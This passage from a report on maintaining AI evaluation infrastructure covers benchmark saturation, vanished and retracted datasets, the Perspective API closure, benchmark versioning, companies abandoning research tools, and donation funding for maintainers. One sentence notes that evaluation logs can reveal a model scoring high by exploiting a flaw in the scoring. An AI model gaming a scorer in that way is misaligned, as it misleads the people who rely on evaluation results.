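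A test can also stop being useful because models become too good at it. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, tests whether a model can tell if two photographs show the same person. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the best reported accuracy on one version of the task rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by 2021. Scores can rise faster on newer tests. Humanity's Last Exam has about 3,000 expert-level questions, and the best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025. By late 2026, the best models scored several times higher when they could use tools.

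Near the top of the scale, a test stops separating models. Abbas and colleagues compare two models by combining their standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Suppose one model gets 60% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 80%, so the second makes half as many mistakes. The difference is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about four points either way. If the scores are 99% and 99.5%, the second model again makes half as many mistakes, but the difference is 0.5 points, give or take 0.8, so we can't tell from the test which model is better. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows the interval, but the result could then depend on as few as five questions, and a handful of wrong labels could easily reverse it.

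### Files that disappear or stop loading

Even an evaluation with good questions is unusable if nobody can load them. Version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's `datasets` library dropped support for loading scripts, which broke datasets including GAIA, a test of general-purpose AI assistants. NelsonGc reported the fault on GAIA's page in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*. The dataset's maintainer replied that they had not had time to change the format and would welcome a fix from someone else.

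Another user then offered a converted version. GAIA's questions come with attachments needed to answer them, including PDFs, images and spreadsheets, and the new format had no single column type that could open them all. The user suggested keeping a column of file paths so that people could still fetch the original files, which a careless conversion might have lost.

Sometimes only part of a test disappears. MLE-Bench tests AI agents on machine-learning tasks from 75 past competitions on the website Kaggle. In February 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals changed their version of it to skip a competition about recognising right whales because its data was no longer available, according to Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*.

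Skipping a task lets the rest of the test run, but it can change a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. A model that solves 15 of 20 tasks scores 75%. Dropping a task it failed raises the score to 15 out of 19, or 79%, and dropping one it solved lowers the score to 14 out of 19, or 74%.

Datasets can also disappear for legal reasons. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, went offline after The Art of Problem Solving, an education company, sent a copyright notice. Inspect Evals still lists the evaluation, with a note about the removal.

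Even finding out which data a paper used can be difficult. Peng and colleagues looked for 38 face and person recognition datasets and could not locate three of them. Two more survived only in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Some of the 38 had no name, and none had a DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to a record of a dataset after its files have moved or disappeared.

### The closing of Perspective API

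Some tests use an outside service to score a model's output, rather than a fixed answer key or a scorer of their own. Toxicity tests, which measure how often a model writes abusive text, have often relied on Perspective API, a free online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Researchers send it text and get back a score from 0 to 1.

Jigsaw's Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a separate tool as a reason and offers no direct help with moving to another. The service became a standard part of AI research during its decade of operation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. A Jigsaw manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation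 tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it in their work on language models.

Perspective's scores had been unreliable over time long before Jigsaw announced the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without always telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give to models to complete. Perspective had scored the openings by September 2020 and rated 21,744 of them toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues sent Perspective the same openings in February 2023, it rated only 11,676 toxic, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

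They also rescored text that 37 models had written for HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The scores of 13 models changed on HELM's main toxicity measure, and this moved 24 models up or down the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its text had not changed. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, so the drift did not make the whole ranking useless. But a researcher who compared a new model's score with an old published one could easily have mistaken a change in Perspective for progress in safety.

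Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. This archive lets researchers check old findings and compare other classifiers with Perspective on the same texts. But it can't score what a new model writes, so tests that depend on Perspective won't work on new models unless someone replaces the scorer. To protect privacy and respect the original licences, the archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, and some of those texts may disappear from the sites that host them.

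The obvious replacements for Perspective have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data released by Jigsaw and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so its scores can also change without warning. Hartmann and colleagues found no classifier that had both fixed versions and a clear definition of what it measured.

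Many alignment evaluations now use a language model as the judge, as Petri does. If the judge is a company's model, the company can retire or replace it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using models with public weights and clear version numbers, and publishing the judge's settings and instructions. A group that saves a copy of the weights can still run the same judge years later.

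### Retracted data that stayed in use

The creators of a bad dataset can take it offline, but they can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. Peng and colleagues studied two datasets that were taken offline in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of face photographs from the web, and many of the people it labeled as celebrities were private people who had not consented. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, and its creators had broken the university's rules on research with human subjects.

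To find out who still used the data, Peng and colleagues first listed each dataset's derivatives, the datasets or models that other people had made from it. They then searched for papers that cited the original or a derivative and read a sample of about 20% to see which had used the data. They covered 946 papers in total, including those for LFW, which was still available.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
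|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up the last row suggests roughly 275 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC in papers from 2020. These are probably underestimates, because Peng and colleagues kept finding derivatives that were not on their list. But some of the 2020 papers may report work that began before the retractions. The study also can't show how much the datasets would have been used if they had stayed online, so the retractions may have reduced their use.

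Most of the later use came through derivatives. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but two derivatives that contained its images were still available. MS-Celeb-1M survived on two file-sharing and archive sites, in five derived datasets, and in models trained on it and posted in 20 GitHub repositories. Somebody who downloaded one of those models might not know about the retraction.

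The creators also did little to explain themselves. Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over" but gave no reason on the dataset's website. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in a student newspaper. Neither team told researchers on its dataset's page to stop using the data.

Copies are useful when the original dataset breaks. When one dataset stopped loading, the advice in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003* was to switch to someone else's copy. But relying on copies also keeps withdrawn data in use, unless the copy links to a page that explains why the original was withdrawn.

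### How to withdraw a dataset

Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets, including ImageNet and the two in Peng's study, that their creators had withdrawn fully or in part. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a set of small pictures whose labels included slurs, had asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. The paper proposes a standard procedure for "deprecating" a dataset, which means announcing that people should no longer use it.

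The creators first write a public report that gives the reasons for the withdrawal and the risks of continued use. It includes a plan for cutting off access, telling users, and dealing with derivatives that have the same fault, along with an appeals process and a timetable. In the paper's invented example, a laboratory withdrawing six million photographs of faces emails everyone who applied for the data, allows 30 days for appeals, and promises to answer each within 15 days.

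The next part of the report covers what happens to the data after the withdrawal. In the example, the laboratory keeps one copy and lends it only to researchers auditing the dataset's effects. The report ends with instructions for handling the dataset in publications. Luccioni and colleagues want conferences to make authors confirm that they have not used deprecated data, and to reject papers that break the rule.

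Each dataset also gets a DOI on release, and the DOI leads to the report if the dataset is withdrawn. An established body, such as a major conference, keeps a central list of deprecated datasets, where users can report problems.

The conference check looks like the most effective step, because it works even if an author got the data from an unknown copy. But it doesn't cover companies that train models in private and publish nothing. The central list needs an owner with a steady budget, so Luccioni and colleagues want a large conference or professional association to run it rather than volunteers.

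The procedure needs some changes when the fault is a wrong answer key. Restricting access makes sense for face photographs taken without consent, because every remaining copy may harm someone. But researchers need the old version of a faulty safety benchmark to work out which published results were wrong, so a clear warning and a link to the corrected version would usually be better than removal.

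Other researchers have built on the idea. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends a similar report, and *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises dataset users to plan for deprecation. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) extends the procedure to benchmarks and adds a milder option, in which the owner repairs the faulty parts and keeps the rest. It also proposes letting outsiders, such as government agencies or industry groups, deprecate a benchmark whose developers have left. These proposals don't show that dataset owners follow the procedure. Inspect Evals' note on MATH, a modest example of current practice, gives the reason for the removal and names who asked for it, but doesn't suggest a replacement.

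### Corrections and versions

Researchers may need the faulty version of a dataset for years after its errors are corrected, because published scores depend on it. Most people who use ordinary software never need the old version once a bug is fixed.

Suppose an old model scored 80.0% on a 1,000-question test. The test's owner then corrects 30 wrong answers in the key without announcing it, and a new model scores 82.0%. If the old model had answered 24 of those 30 questions correctly, its score under the corrected key would be 82.4%, slightly higher than the new model's. Anyone who doesn't know the key changed would mistake the new model's score for progress.

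Owners therefore need to name each version and keep the old ones available. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* recommends a new version number whenever any file changes. EleutherAI's widely used open-source lm-evaluation-harness gives each test its own version number. Contributors must raise the number after any change that breaks comparisons, and record the date and the reason.

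Inspect Evals does the same for its tasks, which now number more than 200. MLE-Bench moved from version 3-A to 4-B a week after the whale competition was removed from the benchmark, partly because the maintainers had raised a time limit to six minutes per task. Models may do better work with more time, so a higher score under 4-B doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

Inspect Evals suggests two ways to restore a fair comparison. Researchers can rerun the older models on the new version of the benchmark, or run the new model on the old version. If there are 12 older models and each run costs $200, rerunning them would cost $2,400 per correction, and companies may have retired some of those models. Using the old version requires only one run, but it keeps whatever fault the correction removed.

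If a change affects only the marking, researchers who have saved the models' answers can mark them again with the corrected key without rerunning the models. HELM's creators had published the models' answers, so Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore them, and they urge other researchers to do the same. They also suggest that maintainers of benchmarks with an outside scorer keep a small fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the scorer has changed, and the maintainers need to rescore every earlier model.

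Version numbers also have to cover the data. If an evaluation downloads whatever file is currently on a dataset's page, it can change even when its code doesn't. The evaluation should request a specific version of the file or compare the file's checksum with the expected one.

### Checking a reimplemented evaluation

Inspect Evals faces a further risk because much of it consists of other people's tests, rewritten for a new harness. Even when a dataset is sound, rewriting the test can change how the questions are presented or make the marking too strict. The maintainers looked for such errors by checking that a new version scored within 5% of the published result, but contributors of new evaluations now have to arrange that comparison themselves.

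A sample of 100 questions is too small to check this reliably. If a model gets about half the questions right, reducing the 95% margin of error to five points takes roughly 385 questions. At $1 per question, the check costs $385, while the maintainers' usual limit is $100. An agent that works on each task for an hour could cost far more. Maintainers also pay again when they update an evaluation.

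Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a maintainer must also decide how often to repeat each one. Abbas and colleagues run 100 questions ten times each and measure two kinds of variation. The first, W, is how much the model's score on a single question varies from run to run, averaged over the questions. The second, B, is how much the average scores differ between questions. With n questions and K runs of each, the standard error is approximately

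√((B + W/K) / n).

Once W/K is much smaller than B, further repeats barely reduce the standard error. For example, if B is 0.15 and W is 0.10, one run of 100 questions gives a standard error of 5.0 points, and five runs reduce it only to 4.1. Running 500 different questions once would cost the same and reduce it to 2.2. Repeats are therefore most useful when a benchmark has few questions and the maintainer has already used them all.

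Tests of AI agents are harder to check by comparing scores with published results, because they often have few tasks and the model may fail every one. If a broken tool in a new version of a test makes success impossible, the model will score zero, which still matches a published score of zero. Contributors therefore read the logs of such runs to see whether the agent failed for an obvious reason that they could fix. Reading logs can also reveal that a model got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

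Even an exact match with the published score shows only that two programs do the same thing. Abbas and colleagues found that the original code for published benchmarks often has bugs, and a faithful copy will have the same ones. To check whether the code is correct, somebody has to read a sample of the questions, the answer key and the models' replies.

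## Tools kept up by companies, and what happens when the company stops

Reading answer keys and transcripts takes skilled people many hours. Companies can often pay for that time when volunteers can't give it and small grants can't cover it, but companies can also move those people to other work at short notice. OpenAI and Meta have each dropped a tool that many AI researchers relied on.

### Why companies give software away

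A company that publishes its code also helps its competitors, so it usually expects some benefit that they won't share equally. For example, outsiders who learn the company's library may improve it, and the company can see their work before offering them a job. If the library becomes a standard, researchers elsewhere also publish new methods in a form the company's staff can use immediately.

Companies also contribute to open-source software to save work and to compete with rivals. A company that fixes a fault only in its private copy has to merge the fix again whenever the public version changes. It avoids this work if the project accepts the fix. Releasing a free program can also hurt a rival that sells the same type of software, and a company that earns nothing from that type loses little by giving one away.

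These benefits partly offset the free riding described earlier. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Németh and Wachs, 2025) cites research finding that companies that contributed to open-source software gained more productivity from it than companies that only used it, because their staff learned by doing the work.

In 2025 the economists Emery, Lim and Ye estimated what a release is worth to the company that makes it, and arrived at $849,000 per project. They used an event study, which infers the value of an event from the way investors react to it. In its simplest form the calculation is

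value = (actual share return − expected return) × the company's market value.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion publishes a library, and its shares rise 0.3% on a day when the market's movement would predict 0.2%. The extra 0.1% is worth $10 million, but most of it will have nothing to do with the library. A gain of $849,000 is only 0.0085% of the company's value, and share prices commonly move by more than 1% in a day. If the unexplained daily movement is typically 1.5%, simple averaging would require roughly 125,000 releases to distinguish a gain that small from zero. The estimate therefore depends heavily on statistical assumptions about which part of each movement the release caused.

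In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Huang (2025) objects that the results are correlational, not causal. A company might publish code in the same week as a new product. Even if the figure is right, it measures what investors expect at release, not whether the company gains anything by answering issues three years later.

### How support ends and what users can do

A company's support for a code library often fades. The company moves the maintainers to another product, or its priorities change and it doesn't replace people who leave. The repository stays online, so users may not notice for months. But a hosted service can end in a day because it runs on the company's computers.

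A company can also keep maintaining a tool but publish new versions under a more restrictive licence. It can't withdraw the open licence from versions it has already released. In 2023, HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, and a group of users and competitors forked the last open version as OpenTofu.

Users of an abandoned tool can freeze it, replace it or fork it. Freezing the last working version and its dependencies takes little work and is enough to reproduce a finished paper, but a frozen tool won't support new models or receive security fixes. Someone else maintains a replacement, but its scores may not be comparable with the old ones. People who fork the tool keep the same code, but they take on maintenance that the company no longer thought was worth paying for.

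### Theano, Gym and Papers with Code

Theano, one of the first deep learning libraries, was developed at MILA, a university laboratory in Montreal. Company-backed libraries such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch replaced it. In September 2017, after almost ten years of development, MILA announced that it would stop adding features after version 1.0 and do minimal maintenance for one more year. According to Synced's *RIP Theano* (2017), the developers no longer thought supporting the library was the best way to help new research. Version 1.0 came out on 15 November (mloss, *Project details for Theano*).

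In the forum thread *Future of Theano*, on a site for users of the statistics language Stan, one person objected that an organisation can't really kill an open-source project by withdrawing support, and hoped that someone would take over. Most deep-learning researchers had switched to a rival library, but the developers of PyMC, a statistics library that was built on Theano and would have stopped working without it, eventually took over the code. Their version survives as PyTensor.

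OpenAI's Gym gave researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a standard way to connect their algorithms to games and simulations. OpenAI released it in 2016 and devoted few resources to it afterwards. By late 2020 nobody was maintaining it, according to the Farama Foundation (2022), although people had installed it tens of millions of times by 2022. In early 2021 OpenAI gave control of the repository to volunteers who had built a similar library, PettingZoo. They found that Gym often would not install properly.

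On 25 October 2022 the volunteers announced the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, and moved their work to a fork called Gymnasium. They already controlled Gym's repository, but they wanted a neutral owner and permissions that OpenAI had not given them. Forks are risky in this field because researchers can compare algorithms fairly only if everyone uses the same version of a simulation. Farama expected no split, since OpenAI had no plans to develop Gym further and most users could switch by changing one line of code. The move worked, and *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on the new library, reports more than a million downloads in April 2025. The Farama Foundation now has 12 core members who lead its projects.

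Papers with Code was a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked models by benchmark results. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019 and closed it on 24 July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. The next day a co-founder of Hugging Face announced a partnership with Meta to replace it.

The closure removed the live rankings and the interface other programs used to fetch them, according to *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* by CodeSOTA, which offers a competing service. A last public copy of the data remains on GitHub, but nobody adds new results to it, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · API* (2026). In a forum comment about a year after the closure, Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, described reviving the site with AI agents that read papers and build the rankings,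 while he checked the results.

### OpenStack and Rust

The best evidence of how often companies leave comes from OpenStack, free software for running cloud computing services. In *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, Zhang, He and Zhou (2022) counted 490 companies that took part in OpenStack's first 18 versions. In a typical version, company employees made about 90% of the commits.

*Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that about 12% of the companies in each version had left by the next one. OpenStack publishes two versions a year, so at that rate half of any group of companies would be gone in less than three years. The companies that left had usually contributed less than those that stayed, so the project lost a smaller share of its work than of its companies. Developers most often said that a company left for business reasons, because it had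 either achieved what it wanted from OpenStack or failed to.

A company's departure does the most damage to projects where it does most of the work. In any given version of OpenStack, one company could be doing most of the work on about 70% of the projects. Rackspace, a cloud company, launched a networking project called quark in the seventh version, and quark became inactive when Rackspace withdrew in the fifteenth. Projects dominated by one company also attracted fewer other companies and volunteers. Some developers told Zhang and colleagues that small contributors feared becoming free labour for the main sponsor. That is plausible, but one company may also end up doing most of the work because nobody else is interested.

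Mozilla developed the programming language Rust from an employee's personal project, then laid off many of the people working on it in August 2020. The effects extended well beyond Mozilla's own staff. Németh and Wachs followed nearly 30,000 developers and 40,000 projects that used Rust. They estimate that weekly commits immediately fell 9% below what they would otherwise have been, and that growth slowed afterwards.

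In the first half of 2020, developers with Mozilla email addresses made only 1.1% of the commits. Some employees probably used private addresses, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Former Mozilla developers and their close collaborators resumed work fairly quickly. People with weaker links to Mozilla were still doing less six months later, and fewer newcomers joined. Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's backing had reassured outsiders that Rust would last. The evidence comes from one language and one date during a pandemic, so other events may have contributed to the drop. Rust kept growing, with far more users and sponsors than any alignment library has.

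### RubyGems: when the funder takes control

In 2025 the programmers who maintained RubyGems and Bundler, the tools that install shared code for the Ruby language, lost control of them to Ruby Central, a nonprofit that paid several of the maintainers part-time. Ruby Central also ran RubyGems.org, the service from which the tools download that code. But Brockmeier (2025) reports in *The RubyGems.org takeover* that there is no sign the maintainers had ever agreed to give Ruby Central authority over the tools' own code.

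Ruby Central was short of money. The software company Sidekiq withdrew $250,000, about 18% of Ruby Central's $1.4 million budget for 2025, in protest at a conference speaker. This left Ruby Central almost dependent on another sponsor, the online-shop company Shopify, according to heise's *Ruby Central*.

Meanwhile, two engineers, André Arko and Samuel Giddins, were leaving positions at Ruby Central and had started a separate tool that might one day replace RubyGems. Both planned to continue as volunteer maintainers. Ruby Central wanted to end their access to its servers, but server access was tied to access to the code on GitHub, where Ruby Central's open-source director, Marty Haught, had no administrative rights.

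On 10 September 2025 a maintainer acting for Ruby Central gave Haught those rights and reduced the access of Arko, Giddins and a third person. He restored their access six days later. On 18 September, after a board meeting, Haught completely removed four maintainers from the project's GitHub account, including the most active contributor to Bundler, whom Ruby Central had not meant to remove. *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) attributes the complete removal to a mistake, saying Haught did not know how much access the setting he used would remove. Ruby Central tried to invite some of them back but wouldn't give up control, and within a week all six maintainers at the centre of the dispute had been removed or had left.

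The two sides disagree about why it happened. The programmer Joel Drapper, who spoke to about a dozen people involved, reported that Shopify had threatened to withdraw its funding unless Ruby Central took full control. Ruby Central gave security as its reason, and its *Our Stewardship* denies that board decisions depended on funding. Brockmeier quotes a board member who described a deadline after which funding would be lost, but also a former Shopify employee who said his ex-colleagues had assured him that the company made no threat.

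According to the incident report, by 26 August Ruby Central already wanted to remove Arko, before the September meeting at which the pressure supposedly began. Richard Schneeman, who wrote the report, had access to internal messages and logs, but he also sits on Ruby Central's open-source committee. The date is good evidence that Ruby Central wanted Arko out before the meeting, but it doesn't settle whether worries about money led the board to take control of the whole project.

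Arko argued that Ruby Central could have forked the code if it wanted more control. A fork would have given it the code but not the established repositories and package names. Ruby Central also revoked the maintainers' right to publish new versions under those names. On 17 October Ruby's core developers took over the repositories without consulting the people who had lost access. By then, those people had started gem.coop, a rival download service. In 2026 Ruby Central reported that it was in "real financial jeopardy" and had parted with its executive director and its chief financial officer.

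### Company-run and community-run tools

If a company assigns someone to maintain a tool, that person can respond on the day a dependency breaks, while a volunteer may have to wait for a free weekend. OpenAI was one of the best-funded AI laboratories, yet its tool Gym still went unmaintained. The volunteers who took over claim to have done more in under two years than OpenAI had in the previous five. They were unpaid, though, and in 2022 they were asking for donations so that their main developers could work full-time.

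Independence matters more for evaluations than for most software, because an AI company that maintains a test may also use it to evaluate its own models. The company could add support for those models first, or leave a test broken if it makes them look bad. Outsiders can inspect open code for signs of this, but they can't easily see which repairs a company chose not to make. A community project has a similar problem if most of its money comes from one sponsor, as Ruby Central's finances show.

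Neither company-run nor community-run tools reliably last longer. A reorganisation that has nothing to do with a tool can remove its whole team at once, while a community project more often loses people one at a time. The famous cases are also a biased sample, since people write about company libraries that fail, not ones that keep working. There is some support for combining the two arrangements. According to the *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024), OpenStack projects had more volunteers when their contributing companies were more varied. If several employers each pay for part of the work, one can leave without taking all the knowledge with it.

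### Evaluation tools from AI companies

AI companies have started to drop evaluation tools too, although the clearest examples are general-purpose ones. OpenAI published a small library, simple-evals, to show how it obtained the accuracy figures it released with new models. In July 2025, OpenAI stopped updating the library for new models and results, according to OpenAI's *simple-evals*. The code stays online as the reference version of three tests, including SimpleQA, which checks short factual answers. Users lose fairly little, because a reference version is supposed to stay the same, but the table of results ends with models from early 2025.

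The closure of OpenAI's Evals platform affects users more because developers stored and ran their tests on this hosted service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that the service would end, made existing tests read-only on 31 October, and set the shutdown for 30 November. OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source program that runs on the user's own machine.

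In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) describes how to rebuild each test by hand, warns that some scores may differ, and advises users to check any language model they use as a judge. Suppose a team grades the same saved answers on both platforms before the shutdown and gets 82% on the old one and 79% in Promptfoo. It knows that the difference comes from the grading, because the answers are the same. A team that waits until after the shutdown can't make this comparison, so it can't rule out that a lower score means its model got worse.

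Google's closure of Perspective API, described earlier, is closer to safety research. Even a tool that stays open can lose a part that a company supplies. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, with three months' notice, so any evaluation that uses that model as its judge will need a different judge. Companies can also leave in a more orderly way, as Anthropic did when it transferred Petri to Meridian Labs.

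### What to secure in advance

A research group has the most influence over these arrangements before it adopts a tool, while the company still wants users. The group should check the licence first, including whether it covers the test data as well as the code. An open licence protects versions already released, so the group should keep its own copy of one that works.

If the company still owns the name, a fork may need a new one. Gymnasium's users had to change only one line of code, but they also had to hear about the fork. The company could promise in writing to hand over the name and the package listing if it makes no release for, say, a year. It could also promise to announce the end of support. Willison explains in *PyPI now supports project archival* that since January 2025, developers have been able to mark a package as archived on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python libraries,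 to show that they plan no new releases.

The people who can publish a release should come from at least two employers. The project also needs a current list of who holds each password and a procedure for when someone leaves. Ruby Central had no such procedure, and almost two weeks after the removals, Arko found that he could still get into its main server account. Keeping code access separate from server access would have let Ruby Central end one without the other.

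Users of a hosted service need regular copies of everything required to run the tests elsewhere: the questions, the answer key, the instructions to any judge model and the models' saved answers. Somebody should try loading a copy on another machine before anyone relies on it.

A second maintainer outside the company is the hardest thing to secure, because it takes a person's time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a community step in when one company makes more than half of a project's commits. A tool that an AI company has only just released will nearly always exceed that limit, so a more realistic test is whether an outsider can publish a working release without the company's help. If a group that depends on the tool already lends an engineer to approve releases, that engineer could try this once a year. The trial would reveal missing passwords and undocumented steps while the people who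 know the answers still work at the company.

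## Donations and sponsorship of individual developers

A maintainer who has no employer to pay for the work can ask users for money. Adding a donation link to a project's page takes minutes, and a donor who gives $5 a month has little power over the code. But donations rarely add up to a salary, and researchers disagree about how they affect the work.

### How the platforms move money

GitHub Sponsors opened in May 2019. Developers on it list the monthly or one-off amounts they accept and any rewards they offer, such as a mention in the documentation or priority for a donor's bug report. The donor picks an amount and pays through a GitHub account, and Stripe, a payments company, transfers the money. GitHub takes nothing from personal gifts and up to 6% from gifts by organisations. The developer decides how to spend the money. Patreon, an older service for writers and artists as well as programmers,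 works much the same way.

Open Collective gives a project a shared budget. A fiscal sponsor, which the platform calls a fiscal host, holds the donations. Open Collective's *Fiscal Hosts* explains that the project's administrators approve each expense and the host pays it. Anyone can see how much the project received and what it spent the money on. One large host, Open Source Collective, supports more than 2,500 projects. American donors can't deduct gifts to these projects as charitable contributions.

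The choice of donation platform matters when a project changes hands, because a project budget stays with the project. If donors had been sponsoring Bryce Meyer personally for work on TransformerLens, Jonah Larson would have had to persuade each of them to switch their sponsorship when the library changed hands in February 2026.

### How much developers receive

GitHub Sponsors has passed on more than $100 million since 2019, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. More than 280,000 sponsors have supported over 70,000 developers and organisations, or about $1,400 per recipient over seven years. The first $10 million took nearly two years, while the latest $10 million took five months. Organisations supplied nearly 40% of the money in 2022, and their average sponsorship was almost 15 times as large as an individual's.

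For *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships*, Hiltz and Ghaleb (2026) collected a sample of public profiles over 72 hours. They found 40,549 accounts that gave money, 7,343 that received it and another 1,256 that did both. These numbers are much lower than GitHub's, probably because GitHub counts everyone who has taken part since 2019, while one-off gifts soon disappear from public profiles.

Most developers who seek sponsorship don't get any. In *GitHub Sponsors*, Shimada, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found 9,363 individual developers with a sponsorship profile in July 2021, of whom 39% had a sponsor. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) looked at 7,465 developers who had been active for at least three months after setting up a profile. Only 6% of them had received more than ten sponsorships, and 25 had received more than 100.

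Donations on the older platforms follow the same pattern. Overney, Meinicke and colleagues (2020), in *How to Not Get Rich*, searched about 78 million GitHub repositories and found 25,885 that asked for donations. They could see the amounts for 817 JavaScript packages that used Patreon or Open Collective. The median package received $55 in nine months, while the most successful received $589,382. Only 5% got more than $1,000 a month, roughly the American poverty line for one person; across GitHub, 10% did. Some of these projects may have had other income, since PayPal doesn't publish what people receive.

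Donations are more closely tied to popularity than to the amount of maintenance. Among the JavaScript packages that received donations, the amount rose with stars and downloads but not with the number of other packages that depended on them. On GitHub Sponsors, a developer's number of followers was by far the best predictor of how many sponsorships they had, while their number of commits explained very little. This puts libraries that people use only indirectly, through other tools, at a disadvantage.

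Many projects spend little of what they raise. Of 540 projects that received money through Open Collective, 64% spent less than a quarter of it. Overney and colleagues suggest that some projects were saving for a larger expense and that some maintainers felt uncomfortable paying themselves. About 72% of the money projects did spend went to engineering.

### What an alignment library could raise

Suppose an alignment library wants to pay one engineer $120,000 a year. A sponsor who gives $5 a month gives $60 a year, so the library needs

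120,000 / 60 = 2,000 sponsors.

That is more than the 1,314 sponsors that Caleb Porzio, one of the platform's best-known successes, had in August 2021. Sponsorship allowed Porzio, a web developer, to quit a job.

TransformerLens has no public count of its users, but more than 500 public repositories relied on it, by the 2025 estimate. If 500 repositories represented four users each, all 2,000 users would have to pay to cover the engineer's salary. If only 5% paid, the library would raise $6,000 a year, enough for less than three weeks of the engineer's time. Covering the full salary at that rate would take 40,000 users, which seems out of reach in a field as small as alignment research.

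Ten organisations paying $1,000 a month each could cover the salary, apart from fees. But then the library is back with the free-riding problem.

Small donations can still pay for small tasks. Checking a reimplemented evaluation on 385 questions at $1 each costs about as much as seven sponsors give in a year at $5 a month. A project could ask for money for a specific check and publish the result, so donors would know what they had paid for.

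### What sponsorship does to the work

*Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024), a case study of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the effect of small donations as contested. Some of the studies it cites found faster replies to issues and more maintenance, while others found hardly any effect. The findings differ partly because some studies follow developers after they sign up to receive money, and others after the money arrives.

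In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) did both. To estimate the effect of signing up, they used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. If members of GitHub Sponsors went from ten new repositories to 15 while similar non-members went from ten to 11, the estimated effect would be four new repositories. They gave extra weight to members and non-members who had looked alike before the programme began. They describe their data as covering about 100,000 users, but list only about 56,000 in the data section.

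After the launch, members created 54% more new repositories a month relative to non-members, and also made more commits and opened more issues. Conti and colleagues conclude that the chance of earning money made people work harder. However, they didn't know when each person had joined, so they treated everyone who joined by June 2022 as a member from the start. A developer who signed up in 2021 because their project took off in 2020 would therefore look like a success for the programme. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, but that doesn't rule out this problem.

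To study the effect of the money itself, they compared members who had received a first sponsorship with members who never had. Sponsored developers created more new repositories in the first month and fewer afterward, for an average decline of 16%. They also opened fewer issues, but their number of commits did not clearly change.

*Who, What, Why and How?* used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before an event and checks whether the level or slope changes afterwards. It covered the six months before and after each of two events, setting up a profile and receiving a first sponsorship. Commits rose slowly before each event and fell slowly after it. There was a small burst of commits in the days just after the event, but the effect size was about 0.02, well below the study's 0.147 cutoff for a negligible effect.

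The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the money caused the later decline or whether developers had been unusually active when they signed up. The second explanation would also account for some of the increase that Conti and colleagues found. If developers tend to join near a peak in their activity, members as a group will look more active after the launch than before it, even though each person slows down after joining.

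Overney and colleagues applied the same method to 337 projects, with nine months on each side of the first donation. Commit activity stopped growing after the donation. The time taken to close an issue dropped by about 31%, then went on rising at roughly its old rate. If it would have kept rising anyway, it stayed about 31% lower than it would have been without the donation, so Overney and colleagues may be too pessimistic in calling the effect short-lived. Only 16 of the projects received more than $1,000 in the nine months after their first donation, so the study can't show what a salary would do.

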